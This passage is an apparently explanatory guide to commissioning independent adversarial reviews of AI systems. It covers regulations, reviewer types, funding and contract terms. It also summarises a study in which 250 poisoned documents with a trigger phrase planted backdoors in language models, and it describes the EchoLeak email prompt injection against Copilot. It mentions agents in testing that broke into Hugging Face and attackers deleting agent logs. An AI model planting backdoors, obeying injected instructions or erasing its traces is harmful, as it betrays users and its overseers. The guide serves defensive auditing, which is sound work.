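### Makers of general-purpose models

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. This is the Act's most direct requirement to test by attack, but providers may do the testing themselves.

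NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the Act recommends third-party evaluators to large developers but does not require them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that the EU's Code of Practice for these models sets out when independent assessments are required. These claims are compatible because signing the code is voluntary, though a company that signs takes on its commitments.

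Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, assess a model's systemic risks. They may go without independent evaluators if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. They may also do so if they searched early and could not find qualified evaluators, but they must then allow for the extra uncertainty. Signatories also commit to making their safeguards robust against jailbreaks and against attackers who retrain the model, but they set their own criteria for acceptable risk. A company's signature therefore doesn't show that outsiders assessed a particular model, since the company may have used an exception.

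### Illinois, California and New York

Illinois enacted the first US state law requiring independent audits of leading AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares it with the frontier-AI laws of California and New York (the RAISE Act) and finds that neither state requires an independent audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the audit requirement the Illinois law's biggest difference from the other two.

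The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. A developer qualifies if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Only a handful of companies worldwide are likely to meet both conditions.

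The auditor must have relevant technical expertise, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, though the developer can require them to read it on the premises and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

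The auditor judges whether a large developer has substantially complied with the law, which requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. The risk must come from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

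The law requires a company's framework to describe how it uses third parties to assess its safeguards, but it sets no minimum strength for those tests. It also does not require the auditor to attack any system. If a framework promises that outside testers will spend two weeks trying to jailbreak every new model, the auditor can inspect logs and reports to see whether they did. If another company promises only to rerun a list of old jailbreaks in-house and does so, the auditor has little basis in the law for failing it. An email assistant that leaks a client's files would normally fall outside the audit because the harm is too small.

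SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, would have the state approve private bodies that developers could voluntarily ask to verify their safety work. AB 1405, introduced there the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow rules of conduct. In those forms, neither bill would require a developer to have its system attacked. Both can change or lapse, so companies planning around them will need to check their current status on the legislature's website.

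### Federal measures in the United States

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued in June 2026, set up a voluntary programme for government testing of leading models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes how it works. National security agencies build a classified test of cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models reach the threshold. The government then asks the developers of those models for access for up to 30 days before releasing them to selected partners.

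These tests measure how much a model could help someone attack other systems, not how well the model itself withstands attack. A model could have modest hacking skills and be easy to jailbreak, or the reverse. The Federation of American Scientists also objects that the same official sets the standard and judges compliance with it, with nobody outside to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as third-party assessors.

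The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it. NPR reports that the companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess safety practices. A company could meet that pledge by having its procedures reviewed, without anyone testing its models by attacking them. The value of such a review would also depend on who carried it out and who paid for it, and the question of who should pay is disputed.

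### What voluntary standards add

In Britain, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security in January 2025. It uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Developers *shall* have every system they release tested as part of a security assessment. Developers and the organisations that operate their systems *should* use independent security testers with technical skills relevant to the system. A company can therefore meet every requirement in the code using only in-house testers.

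ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, based its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) on the British code. The standard covers systems that organisations intend to deploy, but not those that academics build purely for research. Like the code, it describes a process for securing a system but does not set the share of attacks that the system must stop.

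The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part surveys statistical, formal and empirical ways of assessing robustness. The second covers formal methods, which can sometimes prove that no change within a stated range will alter a network's answer. These methods would suit the marketplace's limit of 8 brightness steps per pixel if the classifier were small enough for the calculation. The user still has to choose the range and decide how many photographs must pass. Another series, ISO/IEC 42119, gives guidance on testing AI systems. Both series are more useful for planning tests than for deciding whether a system has passed.

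Companies may also show buyers a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certificate is evidence that the company has certain policies and procedures and follows them, but not that anyone tried to break the product.

None of these laws and standards sets a numerical pass mark for resistance to attack, so whoever commissions a review has to set one. A buyer who wants outside testers, a specified number of attack attempts and a maximum success rate for those attempts has to write all three into the contract.

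### Who must have a review

| Measure | Who is reviewed | By whom | On what |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, biometric systems, from 2 December 2027 | Providers that have not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | Notified body | Quality management and technical documentation, with tests if needed |
| EU AI Act, other Annex III systems, from 2 December 2027 | All providers | The provider itself | Its own procedures and documentation |
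| EU AI Act, regulated products, from 2 August 2028 | Manufacturers, as product law requires | Notified body or the manufacturer | Product safety and the AI Act's requirements, including cybersecurity |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Systemic risks, including how well safeguards hold |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2028 | Large frontier developers, every year | Independent auditor | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework |
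| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Developers of leading models | Federal agencies | The models' cyber capabilities |
| White House Accord (voluntary) | The six signatory companies | External auditor or evaluator | Safety practices |
| UK code and ETSI standard (voluntary) | Developers and operators that adopt them | Independent testers, as a recommendation | Security of the AI system |

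## Choosing the reviewer and protecting independence

The law usually lets the system's owner choose the reviewer. The owner should first decide what the review is for, because a firm that is good at breaking chatbots may be poor at judging whether someone else's test was sound.

### Three purposes of a review

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, distinguishes three purposes in its report on third-party assessments.

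One form of review is confirmation, in which the reviewer checks the developer's own testing. The reviewer may rerun tests with the same inputs and scoring, judge whether they measure what they should, or follow the reasoning from the results to the decision to release. This takes statistical skill, knowledge of the subject and good documentation. Reruns can expose faults that a reviewer who only reads documents will miss, such as coding mistakes or scores that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt.

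OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company retrained its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights, to estimate how dangerous an attacker could make them. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat that work, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. The review improved the test, but it couldn't establish whether a different team would have made the models more dangerous.

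Another purpose is to retest the system with methods the reviewer chooses. The Forum calls this "robustness", meaning the robustness of the evidence, not of the system. Attacking the system requires people with red-team experience and sometimes a specialist. A chemist, for instance, may know another way to write a compound's name that a filter doesn't recognise. The result depends heavily on the attackers' skill, so the owner should ask who will do the work and which systems they have broken before.

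The remaining purpose, supplementation, is to supply expertise the developer lacks, such as a biologist's help in designing a test. The Forum says this work is less about judging safety claims, so an owner shouldn't present it as an independent review. People who helped design a test also shouldn't audit it later.

For the marketplace's knife classifier, an auditor who checks the test logs would be confirming, a firm hired to get knife photographs past the classifier would be testing independently, and a weapons expert who explains which knives are banned would be supplementing.

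The Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for models far from dangerous capabilities. Its members are the companies under review, and the suggestion concerns what a model can do, not how easily people can attack it. Exposure also matters when judging resistance to attack. People will attack a public chatbot with methods its owner never tried, so it needs independent testing even if its capabilities are modest.

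### Seven kinds of reviewer

The entries below describe what is typical, and a contract can change most of them.

| Reviewer | Main skill | Usual access | Cost to the owner | Independence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate internal team | Knowing the system | Almost everything | Salaries | Weak | None without permission |
| Security firm | Attacking whole systems, though experience with models varies | What the contract grants | A fee, often by the day | Moderate, since it wants repeat work | None unless negotiated |
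| Accredited laboratory | Running a standard test reliably | The product and its documents | A fee per test | Moderate, but it has an accreditation to lose | Often only a certificate or short letter |
| Government institute | Leading models and national security risks | Sometimes deep, by agreement | Mainly staff time | Strong towards the company, weaker towards politicians | The institute decides, within its agreements and secrecy rules |
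| Non-profit evaluator | Specialised research on leading models | Depends on the company's goodwill | Sometimes nothing | Good if donors pay, but it needs continued access | Often, after the company's review |
| Academics | New attacks and close analysis | Public products and published weights | Low, but the work can be slow | Strong unless the company funds them | Strong, since their careers depend on publishing |
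| Bug bounty | Variety, from many attackers | Usually what any user has | A reward per accepted finding | Mixed, since the owner decides what counts | Limited by the owner's rules |

A separate internal team isn't independent, but it is worth having because it can find the obvious faults before the owner pays outsiders to find them.

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a weakness. It can show that a system is vulnerable, but a month without reports is only weak evidence that the system is secure, because nobody skilled may have been trying to attack it. A bounty should therefore accompany a commissioned review, not replace it.

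Most owners cannot hire a government institute. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the institute's mission as giving governments evidence about the safety of leading AI systems. Neither it nor its American counterpart, named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since 2025, is likely to be interested in reviewing a system used by a maker of brake brackets.

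Labels such as "non-profit" can also go out of date. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. Listing it as a non-profit is therefore no longer accurate.

Exposure narrows the choice further:

- At level 1, the reviewer must be able to make physical test objects. For the isolated inspection classifier, that means someone who understands both cameras and cracked metal. A public bounty is useless because the public can't reach the system.
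- At level 2, the owner needs people experienced in prompt injection. A security firm could attack the consultancy's email assistant from an ordinary outside mailbox, as a real attacker would.
- At level 3, a security firm can work from a customer's account, and the owner can invite selected customers to a private bounty.
- At level 4, an open bounty makes sense alongside a security firm, because a crowd of strangers resembles the people who will really attack the retailer's chatbot.
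- At level 5, the reviewer must be able to compute attacks from the model's parameters. Academics who study evasion are good candidates for the malware detector. For a model with published weights, they have to finish before release.

Potential harm matters as well. Because the consultancy's assistant can send out a client's files, it deserves a more expensive reviewer than the chatbot.

One organisation may not have every skill a review needs. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for each role in the development team. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes him as saying that an audit cannot cover a role missing from the team. Few reviewers are that large. Brundage and colleagues recommend subcontracting and consortia to fill the gaps.

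### A mature example: testing for spoofed faces and fingerprints

Laboratories have for years tested face and fingerprint systems against spoofs, which are fakes such as printed photographs, silicone masks or gelatine fingertips. These tests are an example of review in a field that has agreed on a method. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to test spoof detection and report the results. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory is competent, normally against ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories. The vendor pays for the test, but a laboratory that passes bad products risks losing its accreditation.

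The standard groups spoofs into types, called species, and gives each species its own error rate:

APCER = spoof presentations classed as genuine ÷ all presentations of that species

APCER stands for attack presentation classification error rate. Suppose a laboratory tests an office's face-recognition gate with three cheap types of fake, presenting each 200 times. The gate accepts none of the printed photographs, 2 of the videos on a phone screen and 30 of the paper masks, so the APCERs are 0%, 1% and 15%. The average is about 5.3%, but an attacker who knows the individual rates will bring a paper mask. For attacks of similar difficulty, the highest rate, here 15%, is therefore the one that matters.

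A system that rejects everyone has an APCER of zero, so the laboratory also measures how often the system mistakes real people for spoofs. If it rejects 20 of 1,000 genuine presentations, that rate is 2%. Another measure covers the complete system, where a spoof must both pass as a live person and match the person it imitates.

Vendors often advertise a pass at "Level 1" or "Level 2". These levels come from laboratories and certification schemes, not from the standard, which has no pass mark. Broadly, Level 1 covers spoofs that anyone can make quickly from cheap materials, while Level 2 allows more money, time and skill, for instance to make a realistic mask. A buyer should ask for the scheme's own limits and the highest error rate it accepts.

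A pass covers only the types of presentation attack the laboratory tried, on the product version and camera it tested. It doesn't cover an attacker who feeds a video file directly into the software, because that attack bypasses the camera. This matters little for a guarded office gate but a great deal for a banking app on a phone, where the attacker controls the device and can practise at home. Two products with the same certificate can therefore need different further tests.

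This kind of certification works because the main types of physical spoof change slowly and different laboratories can make nearly the same ones. Jailbreaks change much faster, so a certificate based on a fixed list of them would soon be of little use. An accredited laboratory for chatbots could instead certify how skilled its attackers were and how long they tried.

### Four levels of assurance for leading AI companies

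No comparable system of accredited laboratories exists for auditing leading AI developers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. This level reflects the best current practice, and the paper recommends it as a starting point for leading AI in general. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and examine risks across the company. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

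At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors rely progressively less on the company's word and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. They can rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and they call for research and trials. Therefore, no audit of a leading AI company can yet rule out that the company misled its auditors about something important.

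The levels grade the evidence and not the product. An AAL-2 audit could conclude, with good reason, that a model is easy to jailbreak.

The paper also proposes ways to protect auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Cooling-off periods would apply to people moving between the industry and an auditor in either direction. A non-profit body, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States, could revoke an auditor's accreditation.

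Several contributors work for evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit if more companies commissioned audits. The safeguards would also restrict these organisations, which makes the proposals more credible. But the safeguards would be hard to apply in such a small field. NPR reports an estimate of a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide, and Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the consultancy Adelard, expects experts to have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess. A long cooling-off period would leave even fewer reviewers to choose from.

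### The disputes of autumn 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model library. OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and their report revealed the scale of the attack. The researchers called their investigation "brief", and many people in the field asked for outsiders to have more regular access.

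Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators needed to work inside AI companies with the same access as employees. Its reason was that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release, whereas the Hugging Face incident arose earlier in development. Apollo hoped to do this work itself, but its point about timing is sound.

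On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the right to publish and access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised "employee-like access".

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture, which was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. According to NPR, the two companies didn't mention the potential conflict of interest in their press releases. METR, a non-profit, has been more open. It disclosed that it depends on AI companies for access to unreleased models and gets some free computing from them, which gives it reasons to stay on good terms with them. It said it otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees,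 but that some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work there.

Embedding auditors among the staff they audit also creates a conflict of interest. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that it was a recipe for "cultural capture". Chiodo expected auditors to find it harder to criticise staff they join for Friday drinks. But he also said that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless as none.

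#### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR and Redwood's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason but didn't say what he had done wrong, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes him as saying that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. Wang said the reason OpenAI gave was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

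OpenAI denied that it had punished anyone for raising concerns. It said all three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also cited a breach of trust that the researchers' statements had not mentioned. OpenAI said it agreed with their written recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers.

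An outsider can't tell from the public statements who is right. Either way, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs after working with a reviewer may become more guarded with the next one. A reviewer who depends on interviews needs written rules on what staff may say.

#### The November agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

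*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces more of the terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for a redaction because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose that refusal.

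These terms are better than those in the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025. The earlier terms treated an assessor's work on an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information, required written approval before publication and made the contract's terms confidential. Under the new terms, OpenAI can still keep an employee's account out of the report if no other evidence supports it, but readers can learn that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

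Critics said that the programme fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses who is on that list, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

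The four agreements also serve different purposes. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's main audience will be OpenAI's researchers, so much of its work supplements OpenAI's internal work. METR will set its own priorities within a training run that OpenAI has selected, which is closer to independent testing. The programme mainly examines whether models misbehave during training and internal use, so even favourable reports would be little evidence of how easily a stranger could jailbreak ChatGPT.

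### Who should pay

The company under review usually pays. It has the money and can arrange access quickly, and this works for systems of any size. But a reviewer who wants the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, the auditor that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron and ignored signs of fraud there. OpenAI says it offers all its assessors money or free use of its models and never makes payment depend on results. That removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but assessors may still hope for repeat work.

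A company can put pressure on a reviewer without paying anything. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with the Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and cut back its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says at least 20 business days are often necessary. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

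A reviewer paid by government does not need to please the company and may know about secret threats. But ministers can change an institute's priorities, and a government that wants its own AI industry to lead may not welcome bad news about it. Brundage and colleagues also doubt that governments should be the only source of technical expertise and capacity. Government money would go mainly to reviewing the most powerful models, leaving the owners of email assistants and malware detectors to pay for their own reviews.

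Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund to which leading AI companies would each contribute, for example, 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 that would have been roughly $10 million to $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Assessors would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference. Germany's TÜV inspection bodies began in a similar way, when more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers after one exploded at a brewery in 1865.

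The fund would break the direct link between a company and its assessor, but the money would still come from the companies as a group. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, start the fund. If contributions were voluntary, a large company could also threaten to leave after a harsh report. A compulsory levy would remove that threat but would need legislation.

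The pooled fund looks like the best of the three for the few largest developers, provided contributions are compulsory. Smaller owners will mostly have to pay for their own reviews, though a trade association or an insurer could choose the reviewer for them. If the owner chooses, someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date should sign the contract, such as a member of the board's audit committee.

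### Terms to put in the contract

The contract should settle these points before work begins. The periods are suggestions, and the scope and access need a schedule of their own.

- The review's purpose is confirmation, independent testing or supplementation, and the owner will describe it that way in public.
- The owner pays a fixed fee on a fixed timetable, whatever the result. The reviewer holds no shares in the owner's company and sells it no other services during the review or for a year afterwards.
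- Both sides disclose financial, business and close personal ties from the past three years, and the reviewer includes them in the published report.
- Nobody on the review team has worked for the owner in the past year or will take a job there in the year after the report. The owner changes reviewer after an agreed number of years.
- The reviewer chooses the methods and the team. The owner may object to a team member only in writing and with reasons.
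- The reviewer may publish without the owner's approval. The owner gets 30 days to correct factual errors and fix weaknesses, and the reviewer may extend this if publication would help attackers. OpenAI's own principles for assessors also ask for time to fix findings, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*.
- The owner may redact only personal data, trade secrets, legally privileged material and details that would help an attacker, and never a finding because it is unfavourable. The reviewer marks each redaction and explains how it affects the conclusions.
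- The reviewer may publish these terms, any limits on time or access, and any refusal by the owner to confirm what an employee said.
- Employees may answer the reviewer's questions on listed subjects, and the owner will not penalise them for doing so in good faith. The contract names someone who can quickly settle whether a doubtful item is confidential. A general policy on raising concerns, such as the one OpenAI (2026) published in January, may not settle what staff can tell a reviewer in an everyday working conversation.
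- A named person outside both organisations settles disputes. If the reviewer withdraws, it may say publicly that it did so and why.

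## Deciding what to examine and what access to give

The contract needs a schedule listing the parts of the system the reviewer will examine and the access they will get to each. If the schedule covers only the model, the review can miss the weakness an attacker would use. For example, the marketplace's sellers could swap a photograph after a listing went live, and no test of the knife classifier would have revealed that.

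Most systems divide into six layers: the training data and suppliers, the model, the safeguards, the application with its tools and permissions, the logging and response, and the people who can overrule the system or shut it down. The reviewer needn't spend equal time on each. But if the parties leave a layer out, they should record the omission and the reason in the schedule, because the reviewer's conclusion won't cover that layer.

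### A checklist of 44 requirements

An owner drawing up a schedule for the first time can start from a checklist that Owotogbe and colleagues completed in 2026. They derived 43 requirements for a robustness audit from 74 papers, which they selected from 2,890 records found in three academic databases and Google Scholar. In July and August 2026, 128 practitioners rated every requirement on a five-point scale, and 81.2% of the ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". Two respondents pointed out that the list omitted models, data and services from outside suppliers, so the researchers added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated.

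The checklist covers natural faults as well as attacks. Under the requirements that bear most directly on attack, the auditor should:

- state which attacks the audit covers
- trace the origin of the data and check it for contamination
- probe the model with adversarial examples
- test whether safeguards on the output work
- identify outside components that could fail or change
- reproduce failures that involve several layers
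- check the monitoring and the logs
- establish when a person must step in
- reassess the system when new attack methods appear.

The high level of agreement is only weak evidence that the list is right. Of the 1,720 people the researchers invited, 8.3% replied, and 40% of the respondents had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness. It is also easy to agree that an audit should check data quality, and the survey didn't make anyone choose what to drop when the budget runs out. The literature search may have missed technical papers on attacks, because it looked only for papers that mentioned practitioners and interviews or surveys. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has yet tried the list in a real audit. An owner can use it to notice omissions, but a review that follows it could still be poor.

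### The six layers

#### Training data and suppliers

The reviewer finds out where each dataset, ready-made model and code library came from, who could have altered it, and whether the owner would have noticed. Good evidence includes dated records of sources and changes, and checksums, which are short codes that no longer match if anyone alters a file. Some owners also keep a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. Owotogbe and colleagues mention an AI version that also lists models and datasets. The reviewer needs outside-the-box access for all of this, because a review without it can pass a model that has a backdoor.

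An attacker may need very little poisoned data to plant a backdoor. Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an impractical number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data.

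Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A successful attack would make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and counted an increase of more than 50 as success.

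The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect them. For the models with 13 billion parameters, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

The researchers also tried poisoning during fine-tuning, when developers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. They taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data, even when the researchers raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The model generally kept refusing when a phrase was only similar to the trigger, so a reviewer who guesses almost the right phrase will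 probably see nothing wrong.

The study shows that a few hundred documents can plant a simple backdoor, but not that they could make a finished assistant leak files. The backdoor in the models trained from scratch only made them write gibberish, and the one in a separate experiment made a partly trained model switch from English to German. The researchers did not test whether such a backdoor would survive the training that developers later use to make a chatbot refuse harmful requests. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Many current models are also much larger than 13 billion parameters.

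If 250 of the 260 million documents in a training set are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has only about a 1% chance of seeing at least one of them. The reviewer would learn more by finding out who could add documents, how the developer filtered them, and whether anyone could change the dataset after the checks. A fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples is small enough for a reviewer to read in full.

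#### The model

The reviewer first checks which version of the model is running. If a company rents a model from a provider and is set to use the "latest" version, the model may change during the review. The reviewer then attacks the model directly, with the other layers switched off where possible.

The developer's own test results count as evidence if they come with the version, the settings and the number of attempts, and if the reviewer can rerun some of them. The reviewer needs at least black-box access, and white-box access too if attackers can get a copy of the model. A review that tests the model only through its filters can miss weaknesses in the model that a good filter hides. Those weaknesses then show up when the filter fails, or when the owner reuses the model in another product without it.

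#### The safeguards

Safeguards can share a weakness, though some owners count them as if they were independent. A chatbot might have one filter on the user's messages, another on its replies, and a monitor that looks for suspicious accounts. If all three depend on the same list of barred words, an attacker who finds an unusual spelling missing from the list gets past them all.

To find shared weaknesses of this kind, the reviewer has to test the safeguards separately and together. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to compare the system's behaviour before and after the owner adds a safeguard. If the same failures remain, the owner can't cite the safeguard as proof that the problem is solved. The reviewer needs a test copy of the system with an off switch for each safeguard, and a log of which safeguard stopped which attempt. To test account bans, the reviewer also needs a few accounts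 the owner is willing to ban.

#### The application, its tools and its permissions

For this layer, the reviewer traces where outside text enters, what the system can read and change, whose permissions it uses, and how information can leave. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, describes a case that resembles the consultancy's email assistant. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security Labs found a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which they named EchoLeak. They showed that an outsider could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot leak private data to an outside server.

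The attack needed a model that obeyed the hidden text, access to private data and a way to send that data out. Testing the model alone might have shown that it sometimes obeys such text, but not that an attacker could use this to steal files. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend reproducing failures that involve several layers, and stating which combinations nobody could test.

A permission setting that the reviewer has checked is often the best evidence of what an attacker can't do. If an AI assistant can send files only to colleagues, an attacker who controls it completely still can't email one to a stranger. The reviewer should then look for other ways information could get out, such as a link in a summary that passes it to the website's owner. For this work, the reviewer needs the configuration files, the source code and an ordinary user's account, but usually not the model's parameters.

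#### Logging, detection and response

Suppose one hostile email in 500 gets through. The owner may be able to accept that rate if staff notice the attack after 20 emails and block the sender. If nobody is watching, the attacker can keep sending them.

The reviewer can test whether the security staff would detect an attack by running one without telling them when it will happen, although one senior person must know. The reviewer records how long the staff take to notice the attack, then asks them to reconstruct it from the logs alone. Owotogbe and colleagues list what the logs should contain, including inputs, outputs, the model version, settings, alerts and failures. The owner should keep the logs for a defined period and protect them from alteration, since an attacker who controls an agent may try to delete its traces.

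An email assistant's logs contain clients' correspondence, so the reviewer may have to read them on the owner's premises. Without the logs, the reviewer can report how often an attack succeeds but not how long it could continue.

#### The people who can override or shut down the system

System owners often respond to a finding by pointing out that a person has to approve each action. Owotogbe and colleagues distinguish between people who only review what a system does, people who can intervene, and people who have the final say. One practitioner they surveyed warned against "rubber-stamping". Someone who approves 200 harmless requests a day may well approve a hostile one too.

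Drills are better evidence than job descriptions of whether staff can catch an attack and shut the system down. The reviewer can mix a few hostile requests into an ordinary day's approvals and count how many get through. The reviewer can also raise a false alarm on a Saturday night and time how long it takes someone to switch the system off. Sometimes this second drill reveals that nobody on duty is willing to use the only switch because it also stops the whole company's email. Both drills require staff time, interviews and the owner's permission.

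### How the questions differ for a classifier, a chatbot and an agent

A classifier sorts inputs, a chatbot answers users, and an agent also acts through tools, so the same layers raise different questions for the malware detector, the retailer's chatbot and the consultancy's email assistant.

| Layer | Classifier: the malware detector | Chatbot: the retailer's support bot | Agent: the email assistant |
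|---|---|---|---|
| Training data and suppliers | Who can submit sample files for the next version? | Who can edit the help pages it uses? | Who supplies the model, and on whose examples did anyone fine-tune it? |
| Model | Can someone with the model file work out how to disguise malware? | Can a user talk it into giving a barred answer? | Does it obey instructions in an email it is summarising? |
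| Safeguards | Do hand-written rules catch what the model misses? | Do the filters work in other languages and spellings? | Does anything check a file before it leaves? |
| Application | Can a file avoid the scan altogether? | Can a reply put a harmful link in front of a customer? | Which folders can it open, and to whom can it send? |
| Logging and response | How does the maker learn about missed malware on offline machines? | Does anyone notice 1,000 odd requests from new visitors? | Can staff trace a leaked file back to the email that caused the leak? |
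| People | Who can withdraw a faulty update? | Who can take it offline at a weekend? | Who approves outgoing files, and do they read them? |

A reviewer with ten days might spend most of them on the detector's model, since attackers can study their own copy in private. For the chatbot, the safeguards deserve the most time, because it can do harm only through its output. For the assistant, permissions are a sensible starting point, because they determine how much damage an attacker can do and the owner can tighten them without waiting for a better model.

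### What a black-box review cannot establish

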